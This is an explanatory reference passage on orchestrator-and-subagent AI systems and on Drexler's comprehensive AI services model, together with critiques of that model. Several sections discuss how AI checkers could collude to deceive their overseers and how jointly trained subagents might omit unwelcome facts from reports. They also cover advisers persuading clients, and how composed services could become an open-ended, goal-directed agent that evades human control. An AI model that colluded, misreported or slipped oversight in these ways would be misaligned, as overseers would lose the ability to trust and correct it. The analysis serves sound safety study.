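# Orchestrators and subagents as a composition of AI services

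## What orchestrators, subagents and AI services are

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task, starts other agents to do the parts, and combines their results. The agents it starts are its subagents. This arrangement is now common in commercial software. Weber (2026) surveyed 22 systems in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* and found that the coding agents of four major providers share one design, a loop that hands work to subagents.

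The idea of an AI service is older and more abstract than that of an orchestrator or subagent. An AI service is a system that performs a kind of task for a client, within limits on time, resources and scope. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI could consist of many such services working together, with no single general-purpose agent at the centre. At first sight, orchestrated systems seem to put that proposal into practice.

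### The agent loop

By itself, a large language model can only take in text and produce text. To let it act, developers surround it with ordinary software, called the harness, and give it descriptions of tools such as a web search, a command line or a database query. When the model writes a tool call, the harness executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call, and the cycle repeats until the model indicates that the task is complete.

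Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Some writers use the word more loosely. Weber, for example, applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. The narrower sense suits orchestration better because starting another agent is a tool call. A model that can search the web in a loop can also start a helper in that loop, if the harness offers a tool for it.

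The loop is limited by the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. At every turn, the model's instructions, the conversation so far and the tool results must all fit into this window. Developers measure it in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In Anthropic's 2025 system the window held 200,000 tokens, and the harness cut off anything beyond that. Problems can start well before the window is full. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models delegate, describes the usual pattern, in which exploratory work pulls long documents into the window and the model's later decisions get worse. The paper also gives speed as a second reason for using subagents, since one loop works through its subtasks in sequence while several loops can run at once.

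### One run, from request to answer

In one test, Anthropic used a request to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. To handle a request like this, the lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan outside the context window, so that the plan survives if the window overflows. Then it splits the job, perhaps by groups of companies, and writes instructions for each subagent.

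A subagent's work depends heavily on the instructions it receives. Anthropic's engineers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries to its task. In early versions, the lead agent could give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. An orchestrator can also decide more than the instructions. *AOrchestra* (2026), which presents a system for creating subagents automatically, describes any agent by its instruction, working context, tools and underlying model. The orchestrator in that system has only two actions, delegate and finish, and does none of the work itself.

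Each subagent now runs its own loop in its own context window, which normally starts almost empty. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a subagent sees neither the user's conversation nor the files the main agent has read. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that it works from a message the main agent writes, along with some standing material such as the project's general instructions. It searches, reads, looks for gaps, searches again, and returns a summary of what it found. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, calls the interface between orchestrator and subagent "fundamentally a prompt". One model writes a task in plain language and another interprets it, whereas ordinary programs exchange data in a format that a programmer fixed beforehand.

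The lead agent reads the subagents' findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it can revise its plan and start more subagents. Once it has enough, it writes the answer. In Anthropic's system, another agent then matches the claims to their sources before the user sees the answer. The lead agent in the 2025 version had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish and could not redirect a subagent while it was running. The subagents also could not coordinate with each other.

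Some invented numbers show how much this division hides from the orchestrator. Suppose an orchestrator starts five subagents, and each of them reads 60,000 tokens of documents and returns a summary of 1,000 tokens. Together the subagents read

5 × 60,000 = 300,000 tokens,

and the orchestrator receives

5 × 1,000 = 5,000 tokens,

which is about 1.7% of the volume. A single agent with a window of 200,000 tokens could not have held the documents at all. The orchestrator has spent 2.5% of a window that size on the summaries and has room for dozens more. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive guide to Claude Code, gives a smaller illustration of the same saving: a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and the main agent receives a result of 420.

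Because the orchestrator receives only that 1.7%, it can miss a subagent's mistakes. If a subagent finds two documents that disagree and reports the figure from only one, the orchestrator sees no sign of the disagreement. It may also not learn that a subagent misread a table, skipped a file or took an action that nobody asked for. The orchestrator can reject a summary that looks wrong, but when a wrong summary looks right, it has little way to find the error without having the work repeated. Nesting makes this worse. If each subagent delegates its reading to its own subagents at the same sixty-to-one ratio, the agent at the top receives one token for every 3,600 that the agents at the bottom read.

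The subagents' work isn't necessarily lost, though. Claude Code stores each subagent's full transcript in a separate file for 30 days by default, and the main agent can often reopen a finished subagent with its history intact and give it further instructions. For the research system, Anthropic's engineers added full tracing after users complained that agents missed obvious information and nobody could see why. People can therefore often reconstruct what happened, but doing so can take a long time. In the invented example, the logs would hold at least 300,000 tokens, or roughly 225,000 words. Checking one answer from the five subagents would take fifteen hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

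### Four arrangements

People use "multi-agent system" for several designs that differ in who divides the work and in who can communicate with whom.

In a fixed pipeline, people divide the work in advance. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* calls a system a "workflow" if it runs language models through "predefined code paths". One model call might write an outline, a second check it against set criteria, and a third write the document. The pipeline can branch, but a programmer wrote every branch, so someone can list every possible route before the system runs.

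In an orchestrator with subagents, a model chooses the subtasks after seeing the request. It also determines how many model calls the job will take, which Weber records as open and unbounded for coding agents. The subagents report only to the orchestrator. Orchestrators are less distinct from pipelines than the definitions suggest. Anthropic classifies the orchestrator pattern as a workflow, even though it says that the orchestrator determines the subtasks, not a programmer. A useful question for anyone inspecting the system is whether a person could have read the list of subtasks before the run began, which is usually impossible with an orchestrator.

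In an agent team, the members can also message one another. *Claude Code Swarms* (Addy Osmani, 2026) describes a version in which a lead agent starts several teammates, each a full agent with its own context window. The teammates share a task list, and one that finishes an item can claim the next open one. They write to one another through a mailbox, so five teammates with different theories about a software fault can try to disprove each other's. A team uses more tokens than subagents that report only to an orchestrator, and its work is harder to follow. If those subagents start none of their own, the orchestrator's log contains every message between agents, but a team lead's log may not include what teammates wrote to one another. The two designs have begun to merge. By July 2026, an ordinary subagent in Anthropic's Claude Code could receive a list of the other named agents in its session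 and a tool for messaging them.

Parallel workers that should stay isolated are useful for exactly the opposite reason. A developer may run the same task several times and take a vote, or have several reviewers look at the same code for security flaws. Their agreement is worth something only if they reach it separately. Suppose three workers each err one time in ten, independently, on a yes-or-no question. A majority of them is wrong with probability

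3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or just under 3%. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and the second and third workers have added nothing. Blocking messages between the workers is therefore necessary but may not be enough, since copies of one model can share a blind spot without exchanging a word.

Isolation also depends on the harness. Workers with separate context windows can still interfere with each other if they write to the same files. Claude Code can give a subagent a private copy of a code repository. However, according to Anthropic, before version 2.1.203 a command could run in the main copy if the private copy had disappeared during the run.

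### AI services and the unified agent

Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program. A typical service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. His standard example is translation, where the job ends once the text is translated. A translation system might draw on enormous knowledge of history or chemistry and still do nothing except translate. Services can use narrower services, and some exist only to coordinate others. Drexler uses the term comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, for a range of services that has grown to cover nearly every task, including developing new services. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that the C in CAIS replaces the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence. The generality belongs to the whole collection of services and to its capacity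 to develop new ones.

In this picture, agents are optional products of AI development. They are useful where somebody wants a system that plans and acts, but Drexler denies that progress in AI requires them. The alternative is a unified agent, a system whose parts all serve one set of goals that persists from one task to the next, so that the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as a single actor. Such an agent could still contain thousands of components. Earlier writing on advanced AI had often assumed something of this kind, a machine that chooses its actions to bring about the future it ranks highest.

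A subagent meets much of the definition of a service. It has a client, a written task with boundaries and often a restricted set of tools, and it usually stops when it has delivered its result. But all the subagents in a run follow one plan, and one agent wrote all their instructions. Often they also run on the same model. In Claude Code, a subagent uses the same model as the main conversation unless someone specifies another. Five subagents might therefore be one generalist started five times with different instructions, rather than five specialists. Drexler's report said little about this possibility. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a largely sympathetic reassessment more than four years later, faults it for neglecting foundation models, the large models that developers train once on broad data and then put to many uses.

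An orchestrated system may consist of separate parts that people can inspect, limit and replace one at a time, or its parts may together form a single agent. If the parts are separate, people can learn a good deal about the system by testing each one and reading what they send each other. If they form a single agent, people also have to work out what goal the whole system is pursuing, which may not appear in any single subagent's transcript. Which description fits may well differ between a research assistant that runs for ten minutes and a team of agents that works for weeks.

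## What the services model says about composed systems

In his 2019 report, Drexler started from a behaviour that somebody wants, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft, and asked how engineers might produce it. Most earlier writers on advanced AI had instead imagined a powerful system and asked how it would behave. Engineers usually get complex behaviour by combining simpler parts, and Drexler expected very capable AI to be developed the same way. Whether an orchestrator with subagents is an example of this depends on his fairly demanding idea of what counts as combining.

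### Coordination as one more service

In Drexler's model, some services exist only to coordinate others, so coordination doesn't require a special kind of entity at the top. A service that designs aircraft might call on narrower services for materials data and airflow simulation, and those might call on others. Coordinating them is a task like any other, and developers can build, test and replace the service that performs it.

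Drexler argues that a collection of services need not be clumsier than a general agent at moving between skills. An agent that passes easily from chemistry to contract law must contain something that coordinates those skills, and treating the agent as a single unit doesn't explain how the coordination works. A full range of services would also include one that coordinates the others and gives users a single interface. He accepts that the result could behave much like the obedient general agent that other writers had imagined. Users therefore can't tell which of the two they have just by using it, and have to look at how it is built.

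The report appeals to the division of labour to explain why the parts of a composed system should be narrow. Chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers can train at the same time because each body of knowledge depends little on the others, and the person who manages a chemical plant needs only a limited share of what the specialists know. Drexler expected machine learning to benefit from specialisation in the same way. He describes a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. The networks' specialities emerged during training, and the design raised the model's capacity about a thousandfold with only minor losses in efficiency.

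His example is an odd choice because those specialists formed inside a single system that developers trained as a whole, and they specialised in peculiar points of syntax and meaning that no client would order as a service. The example shows that dividing labour helps, but not that people will be able to inspect the resulting parts.

With many services available, something has to match each task to a suitable one. Drexler suggests doing this by distance. A trained network can turn the description of a task into a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space of many dimensions, and can place every service in the same space. The system then picks the services nearest to the task. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a task q and a service k, both of length 1, it is

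cos(q, k) = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + qₙkₙ.

In an invented space with two dimensions, one for images and one for language, a request to describe a photograph in words might sit at (0.8, 0.6). A service that labels photographs, at (1, 0), scores 0.80, and a translator, at (0, 1), scores 0.60. A caption writer at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and is selected. Real systems use tens to thousands of dimensions. Two random vectors in such a space nearly always score close to 0, so a high score is unlikely to arise by chance. When Drexler wrote, software could already find the hundred nearest of ten million vectors within milliseconds.

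Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover the space of tasks. A broad service is a large tile and a narrow service is a small one. A task that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a service that develops new services, which takes more time and resources. The picture allows very large tiles, such as a general language model that the system uses repeatedly to perform every subtask in a run. Drexler claims only that a system can cover the space without such a tile, and that matching tasks to services well makes building one less urgent.

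### Composing and partitioning

In Drexler's model, developers compose a system by joining parts that were developed separately. A self-driving car with a voice interface, for example, has distinct components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what the passenger said. Drexler thought that people misjudged the model because they pictured partition, in which developers start with a single system that can do everything and divide it into roles. Dividing a universal intelligence this way seemed artificial to them, but in his view developers never face that problem because they start with the parts.

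He also thought that separately developed parts would often work better. A driving system that learns only from roads will seldom see a child chasing a ball, though this is common on playgrounds. A component that has learned about people in many settings can supply what the road data lack. For similar reasons, he found it implausible that training one undifferentiated system end to end would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

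That expectation has not held up well. Developers now train a large language model on text about nearly everything, and the same model can converse, program and plan. When such a model writes instructions for five copies of itself, the roles come from partition, which Drexler set aside. The tools, however, are separate services. The search engine, the database and the compiler all had separate developers, and people can test each of them without the agents. An orchestrated system can therefore be a partition at the level of its agents and a composition at the level of its tools, and Drexler's arguments apply much better to the tools.

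### Opaque parts inside a transparent whole

Drexler treated the opacity of neural networks as normal, but people can still control the information that goes into them. If information is missing from a component's inputs, both in training and in use, it will be missing from the outputs unless the component can infer it. Inference has limits, since nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics without language. The restriction also applies to the rest of the system, because components cannot pass on information they lack, whatever code they use to communicate.

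Developers can also influence where a capability sits. If a system has access to a good physics simulator during training, and the training penalises wasted computation, the system is unlikely to develop its own. Any use of the capability then shows up as a call to a known resource, which can be informative even when nobody can read the reasoning behind it. Drexler gives the example of a system that organises food production. Its calls to services for preparing and delivering food are unremarkable, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins should set off an alarm. He adds that listing such controls does not show that any of them is sufficient.

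Drexler's argument about missing information depends on the parts of a system containing different knowledge. A subagent that runs on a general language model already has knowledge of both cookery and toxicology, so keeping a document out of its context window removes much less than he supposed. His idea of watching the calls applies better to these subagents, because a log of tool calls is close to the record of access he had in mind.

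### A design service, stage by stage

The report applies the idea to engineering design. Drexler picked this case because it looks dangerous. A good design system has to model the outside world, make plans and communicate with people, the abilities that had worried earlier writers. To illustrate his diagram, suppose a town wants a footbridge.

A conversational component talks with the town's officials, takes in their sketches and produces an informal description of the bridge they want. Another component turns the description into a technical specification, with a span of 40 metres, a maximum load and a budget, and revises it with the officials until they are satisfied. The core of the system then repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. It stores useful results in a library for later projects. A finished design is screened and compared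 with rival designs before anyone builds it. The developers then use experience with the real bridge to upgrade the design service, with the help of separate AI systems.

Drexler expected real systems to divide the work more finely than this, because the methods for designing circuits, airframes and molecules have little in common.

Drexler's safety argument depends on what developers optimise each component to do. Any computation the bridge generator spends on something other than its task makes it less efficient, so stronger optimisation should remove such activity. No component has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some preferred state of the world. Consulting the officials doesn't slow the process down, because finding out what they want is part of designing the bridge. Drexler points out that human engineers organise their work in much this way. A general agent that designed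 bridges would have to do all the same things, but out of sight.

Drexler allows for coordinating services in general terms, but his worked example has no orchestrator, since no component decides how to divide the work while the job is under way. People laid out all the stages before the town made its request. Of the common arrangements of language models, the example is closest to a fixed pipeline with some loops.

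### Why a set of services need not be one agent

Many people in AI safety had assumed that a group of highly capable, rational AI systems would act as one large agent. Drexler called the case for this extraordinarily weak.

The assumption relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Drexler grants that a single service may meet the conditions, sometimes trivially, since a system that acts only once cannot be inconsistent. A group is different because there is no canonical way to combine its members' utilities.

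A small invented case shows the trouble. A proposer and a critic evaluate two designs, A and B. The proposer's utilities are 10 for A and 0 for B, and the critic's are 0 for A and 6 for B. Adding them gives

A: 10 + 0 = 10,
B: 0 + 6 = 6,

so the group seems to prefer A. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Doubling the critic's numbers describes exactly the same critic, and B now wins by 12 to 10. The "group preference" was a product of the units. Game theory supplies a further difficulty: rational agents who interact can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some other outcome they could have had. A client may not mind any of this. It hired the critic to disagree.

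Drexler considers another objection more fundamental. Modeling several agents as a single entity assumes that a client can't choose among them, but a client can decide which agent to ask, and can go to a competitor if one supplier's answer looks doubtful.

He also explains why a set of services might look purposeful. Useful software tends to stay in use, competition improves technology, and firms gain resources by selling things, so the world economy tends towards survival, growth and greater capability. He calls such tendencies tropisms, the botanist's word for a plant's growth towards light. Describing them as the economy's "will" doesn't make the economy an agent with a plan.

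These arguments are good for the systems they fit, but they are weaker for a lead agent and five subagents that all work from the lead's plan, because parts that serve the same objective have no conflicting utilities to combine. The freedom to consult a competitor is also hard to reconcile with the seamless interface that Drexler promised, because a client who talks only to the coordinating service lets it choose whom to consult.

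### When the parts might collude

AI systems' checks on one another fail if the systems cooperate to deceive the people who rely on them. Drexler considers this danger for question-answering systems, some of which propose answers that others criticise. He lists five conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder. The examples here are invented.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
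|---|---|
| Few actors: two inspectors need only agree with each other. | Many actors: forty inspectors would all have to join in. |
| Partial collusion is enough: three corrupt members of a panel of five can outvote the others. | One defector can ruin it: any single member can publish the fault. |
| Similar actors: the reviewers are copies of one model with the same training and objective. | Diverse actors: one system earns credit for designs and another for finding faults in them. |
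| Repeated decisions in full view: bidders who meet at an auction every week can see and return favours. | Single decisions, mostly unseen: strangers submit one sealed bid each. |
| Everyone knows the situation: each bidder knows who will be there next week, and knows that the others know it too. | Nobody has the full picture: no bidder knows how many rivals there are or what they want. |

Ordinary engineering, Drexler argues, tends to produce the right-hand column. Developers who want good answers will have several different systems compete to propose them and will employ diverse critics to find mistakes. They will run fixed copies without memory on separate problems and give each copy only the information it needs. More critics then mean more safety, provided that they are independent. Suppose that each of ten critics has a 30% chance of exposing a deceptive answer. All ten stay silent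 with probability

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028,

or just under 3%. If the ten are copies that always act alike, the figure is 70%, the same as for one critic.

The hardest case is superintelligent systems that collude without ever communicating. Each infers that others like it must exist and that they would all benefit from pursuing a shared goal. Drexler answers in a footnote that systems capable of this inference would also infer that systems unlike themselves exist, including critics and competitors, and would recognise that collusion was risky or infeasible. This answer works only if the systems really do differ. Subagents that share a model with their orchestrator and exchange many messages with it are closer to the left-hand column.

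### Where services shade into agents

Drexler accepts that dangerous agents remain possible under the services model. He concedes in section 12.10 that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe general agents. He also thinks somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it. Comprehensive services would make building one easier, since developing agents would be one of the services.

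More importantly for orchestration, Drexler concedes in section 14.8 that services that interact closely might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He gives no rule for predicting when this would happen. He asks for research on how to design systems that stay stable and transparent, and on which kinds of system could turn into agents. He worries particularly about people who deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as making money. Elsewhere in the report he imagines a learning system with free access to the internet whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system might profit by betting against a company's shares and then crashing a power grid. He also remarks that having the means of control does not prevent accidents or abuse.

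### Six tests

The services model is partly a description of how AI develops and partly a recommendation. The six tests below are this reference's own reading of Drexler's report, since he did not turn the recommendation into a checklist. Each test is given with the passage it is based on.

1. **Specialised, separately testable components (section 12.7).** The parts have identifiable functions, such as vision or motion planning, and developers can test each one alone and reuse it elsewhere. Drexler's reason is that tests are harder to interpret when the function sits inside an agent that may have an incentive to deceive. A job title in a prompt does not pass unless tests of the part alone predict what it will do in the whole.

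2. **Bounded tasks (section 8.4).** The objective has limits in space, time and scope, and developers count resource use and unwanted side effects as costs. Remote effects then add nothing to the system's score. A deadline meets only part of this test.

3. **Readable interfaces (section 9).** People can shape and monitor the information that passes between components. "Readable" goes a little further than Drexler does, since his limits on inputs hold even when nobody can decode the messages. Without decoding, however, a monitor sees little more than which component called which.

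4. **Independent checks (sections 12.8 and 20).** Different systems make rival proposals, review them and try to break them. All of this depends on having reviewers whose objectives and errors differ from those of the system under review.

5. **Development kept apart from use (section I.6).** One process develops and tests a stable product, and the product then does its job without rebuilding itself. Spawning, the starting of new subagents during a run, is a borderline case. The orchestrator leaves the underlying model unchanged, but it produces a worker that nobody has tested with those instructions.

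6. **Strategic choices left to people (section 27).** Machines may take fast tactical decisions, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. People choose the long-term direction from options that AI systems prepare.

The sixth test rests on the claim that keeping people in charge of strategy has few drawbacks. Drexler argues that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could also offer people excellent options. The United States, for example, has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for a very swift response.

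An adviser could still manipulate the choice, and his remedy lies in how developers score the advice. Suppose a plan would bring 10 units of benefit if the client adopted it. An adviser that developers score on actual results has an expected score of

(probability of adoption) × 10.

If an adviser scores 10 when the client adopts its plan and nothing otherwise, it can raise its expected score from 5 to 9 by persuading the client to go from a 50% chance of adoption to 90%. If developers instead score the plan as if the client will adopt it, the adviser gets 10 however likely adoption is, so persuasion doesn't raise its score. Drexler admits that competition may still favour appealing advice. Orchestrators are also hard to supervise for a simpler reason, which is that dozens of small choices that each look tactical can determine the strategy before a person sees any options.

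### Drexler's later case for orchestration

Drexler has returned to the services model in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a June 2025 post, he presents systems in which one model directs others as the architecture he anticipated in 2019.

His main new argument is about cost. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and the best number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameters. The cost therefore grows with the square of the model's size. For the price of training one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train

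(500 / 50)² = 100

models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion. The hundred models would hold ten times as many parameters in total as the single large one, and each would be cheaper to run. Drexler acknowledges that computing isn't the only expense. Somebody with expert knowledge has to choose the data and judge the results, and training a single model on everything has proved, in his words, "unexpectedly powerful". He expects AI assistants to bring the other costs down. So far this is an argument that specialists should win, and he describes the results to date as limited.

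In this newer picture, large models specialise in being generalists. They interpret the request, keep track of the context and delegate, while smaller models supply depth and speed. *Orchestrating Intelligence* compares the large model to the prime contractor for an aircraft, which coordinates a chain of specialised suppliers. One of its examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model draws on 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni is a composed system in the 2019 report's sense, but only some of the packages contain trained models, so it is better evidence for a generalist with specialised tools than for a society of specialised AIs.

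In a footnote, Drexler proposes limiting what the orchestrator knows. If other components hold the detailed knowledge, the orchestrator mainly has to know what to ask for. Developers could filter or rewrite its training data and then give it selective access to outside resources. An orchestrator in a chemistry laboratory might be able to request a synthesis without containing the recipe, and the service that holds the recipe could refuse. Drexler reports no experiment on this, and a lead agent that runs on an ordinary general-purpose model doesn't have its knowledge limited in this way. An orchestrator that knows little could also still be powerful. *Orchestrating Intelligence* warns that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its own.

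He also expects models to exchange vectors taken from their internal representations instead of text. That would make interfaces less readable, though he expects them to remain explicit and the specialised components to remain comprehensible. Prompts are among the most legible parts of present orchestrated systems, and a supervisor could not read the vectors that replaced them.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later post reviewing two years of the newsletter, Drexler writes that orchestration has become central and that "agentic" workflows organise behaviour around tasks, without the autonomous pursuit of goals. He recommends "agency architectures" modelled on the institutions that carry out large human projects. In these, competing models generate plans, and people choose among them with advice from other models. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with defined authority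 and resources, and monitoring brings problems back to the planners. He answers the concern about collusion much as before, arguing that practical systems contain competitors, critics and monitors, so their structure can produce trustworthy results even if no component is reliable by itself. He grants that a system with persistent, unbounded goals would tend to acquire resources and preserve itself, but maintains that having such goals depends on a system's design and tasks, and that high capability alone does not produce them.

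Drexler was right that AI systems would come to coordinate other AI systems. He also concedes, in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models could become. This was a major oversight, because a general model can fill every role in an orchestrated system. Such a system divides labour without separately developed specialists, and his arguments about safety relied heavily on the differences between those specialists.

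## The case that composed services become one agent

Before Drexler's report came out, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which drew on private communication with him, noted that a system might acquire the properties of an agent even if every component was a specialised tool. It also described a worry that competing developers may build agents even if they know how to build safe tools, because an AI system can help people more when they hand over more tasks to it. The critics of 2019 were more specific about how services might turn into an agent.

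### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo presented his main objection as a dilemma. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Weak services are hard to combine because many tasks don't divide cleanly into parts. Ngo's example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on much else that he knew. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another would write them up. He accepted modules but objected to requiring that people specify their roles or at least understand them, since training often finds better divisions than engineers do. But without that requirement, the idea of a service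 becomes so loose that each lobe of a human brain would count as one.

Ngo's worry about powerful services centred on an "overseer", which closely resembles an orchestrator. Developers would train this service to combine the others for whatever task comes up. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and it might have to run for as long as the plans it monitored. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

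Drexler can reply that broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals, as translation shows. But an overseer differs from a translator, who has finished when the text ends, because it is much less obvious when an overseer has finished. Ngo also expected Drexler to say that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, in which case their disagreement would be about how well such an overseer could compete.

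The development of language models has settled part of the argument. Ngo predicted that if many services needed similar faculties, merging them into one system that could learn new tasks quickly would be more efficient. Developers did roughly this when they built general models, and they now run copies of those models as subagents. The parts of an orchestrated system are therefore usually capable enough to combine, and the remaining difficulty is making sure that such powerful parts are safe.

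Ngo and Drexler agreed on more than the dilemma suggests. Ngo expected services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do everything. He also thought superintelligence in the form of services was much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, but he doubted that people would keep it in that form. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and the whole system may then be given a goal like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

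A company could keep a person in charge without losing much speed, because AI advisers would do most of the work and the person would only check it. But that person would have about as much control as a board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive but leaves them to run the company.

### Assembling an agent from services

Readers of the report soon objected more bluntly that, if powerful services are available, anyone who wants an agent can make one by connecting a few of them. A planning service, an executing service and an internet connection might be enough.

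Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute concedes that services could be combined into a unitary agent, but argues that there would be little demand for one because services could already do whatever it would do. However, a few people building agents are enough to cause trouble, and someone who wants money or power may prefer an agent because nobody has to approve its steps. Drexler's plan for defence also depends on responsible groups using advanced services to prepare before dangerous agents appear. They would have no time to do so if anyone could assemble an agent as soon as the services exist.

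A defender of the model replied that connecting bounded services doesn't create a long-term goal. Suppose one service thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another reads the plan and carries out the next step. Neither is trying to achieve anything beyond its own output. A critic pointed out that the plan could still be dangerous. A plan for curing cancer might include deceiving anyone likely to interfere, even though the planner stopped after an hour. The defender conceded this but noted that the deception would be in the plan and not in either service's goals. People can read a plan before anyone acts on it. This is a real advantage, but only if someone does read the plan, and a developer in a hurry can have the planner send it straight to the executor.

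Limits on each service also don't add up to a limit on the whole. If a program calls the one-hour planner every hour and gives it its earlier notes, no single run lasts longer than an hour. After a year, however, the planner has spent

24 × 365 = 8,760 hours

on the same project. Whether the system is bounded depends on what makes the program stop calling the planner.

In Drexler's version of the cancer example, people divide the task into narrower goals with a lot of help from AI, and reject any goal they can't evaluate. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), Peter McCluskey guessed that this would delay a cure by between hours and months, which he thought most people would accept. He was more worried about a poorly funded startup or a lone hacker, who might be tempted to gamble on an agent, but he had some hope that human-level AI would need too many different components for a small organisation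 to handle. He was about 50% confident that the services model plus normal vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI.

Drexler's hope about small organisations looks weaker now, because one general model can supply most of the components he expected a developer to collect. People assemble agents all the time. Only the claim about goals in his reply still holds, since most of these agents work on a task somebody gave them and then stop.

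### Training the services together

In the report, developers usually train each service for its own task. One reader pointed out that they could also train services together. For example, a language service might supply a keyboard corrector, a text classifier and a translator. Each of these can send information about its errors back to the language service, which then adjusts to serve them better. If developers can pass such corrections through the whole network, they can train every service on one final score, a method called end-to-end training. The reader conjectured that a network trained this way is equivalent to some utility-maximising agent.

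That equivalence proves little by itself, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, even if only one that assigns the highest value to whatever the system does. The more useful point is that modularity comes in degrees, since developers can train some services together and others separately.

Joint training can change what a subagent reports. Suppose a subagent finds a document that undermines the answer its orchestrator is about to give. If developers score the subagent on the completeness of its own report, with 1 for including the document and 0 for leaving it out, training favours including it. If they instead score both agents on how graders rate the final answer, and the graders give 0.9 to a confident answer and 0.6 to a hedged one, training favours leaving the document out. The subagent still writes to the orchestrator in plain English, and a supervisor can still read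 every word, but the report omits the one fact the supervisor needed.

Drexler answered this kind of objection by arguing that no single chain of training can cover everything people want done. He expected few direct links between skills as different as organic synthesis and ancient Greek. This argument is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but less so for a single run, in which all the subagents work on the same request and a final score is easy to define.

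Another forecast from the same debate allows for both kinds of system. A structured system of parts tends to do better when data and computing power are limited, but a single integrated system overtakes it once there is enough of both. At any given time, structured systems would therefore perform the most complex tasks. Developers would later absorb those tasks into single models and build structured systems for harder ones. If this is right, orchestration could remain common for a long time, even though almost every particular division of labour would be temporary.

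### An orchestrator as a policy with functions

Drexler's main argument against treating a group as one agent was that there is no canonical way to combine its members' utilities. The following analysis, which is not his, applies that argument to an orchestrator.

At step t, let hₜ be everything the orchestrator has seen so far. Its policy π, the rule by which it chooses what to do, issues a command

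cₜ = π(hₜ).

Treat subagent i as a function fᵢ. It takes the command and whatever part of the world wₜ it can reach, such as files or web pages, and returns a result

rₜ = fᵢ(cₜ, wₜ).

The orchestrator adds the command and the result to its history and chooses again, until it decides to finish.

Suppose first that the subagents have no aims beyond their commands, so they are effectively the orchestrator's tools. An agent with a search tool can choose the action "search", and an orchestrator can also choose "get forty documents read and summarised". That action is much larger, but the orchestrator's policy π still makes the choice. Drexler's argument doesn't apply, because with only one set of preferences there are no conflicting utilities to combine. The whole system is as goal-directed as the orchestrator. If the orchestrator is trying to answer a question and then stop, so is the system,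 but an orchestrator with an open-ended goal can use all its subagents to pursue it.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) offers a way to diagram the difference. A causal influence diagram shows the decisions in a system and the utilities they serve. In the paper's diagram of Drexler's model, each service has its own decisions and utilities, and the output of one service feeds into another. In a diagram of the orchestrator just described, the subagents would have no utilities of their own, and only the orchestrator would make decisions.

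Drexler's report adds that fixed functions can't collude adaptively, because they can't negotiate or change their behaviour to suit another agent's purpose. That is true, but they also can't object to a bad command.

Errors don't change the picture much. If subagents carry out each command correctly 90% of the time, a plan that needs ten commands goes as intended with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Such a system is clumsy, but there is still only one plan.

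Actual subagents are language models, and training gives them dispositions that aren't in their commands. For example, a subagent may refuse a harmful instruction, which is welcome but reflects an aim beyond its command. Once subagents have their own aims, those aims can conflict with the orchestrator's, and Drexler's argument applies again.

Copies of one model may share their aims, however. Suppose every agent ranks outcomes by the same utility function u, with agent i measuring it on a scale aᵢ that is greater than 0. Their total is

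a₁u + a₂u + … + aₙu = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)u,
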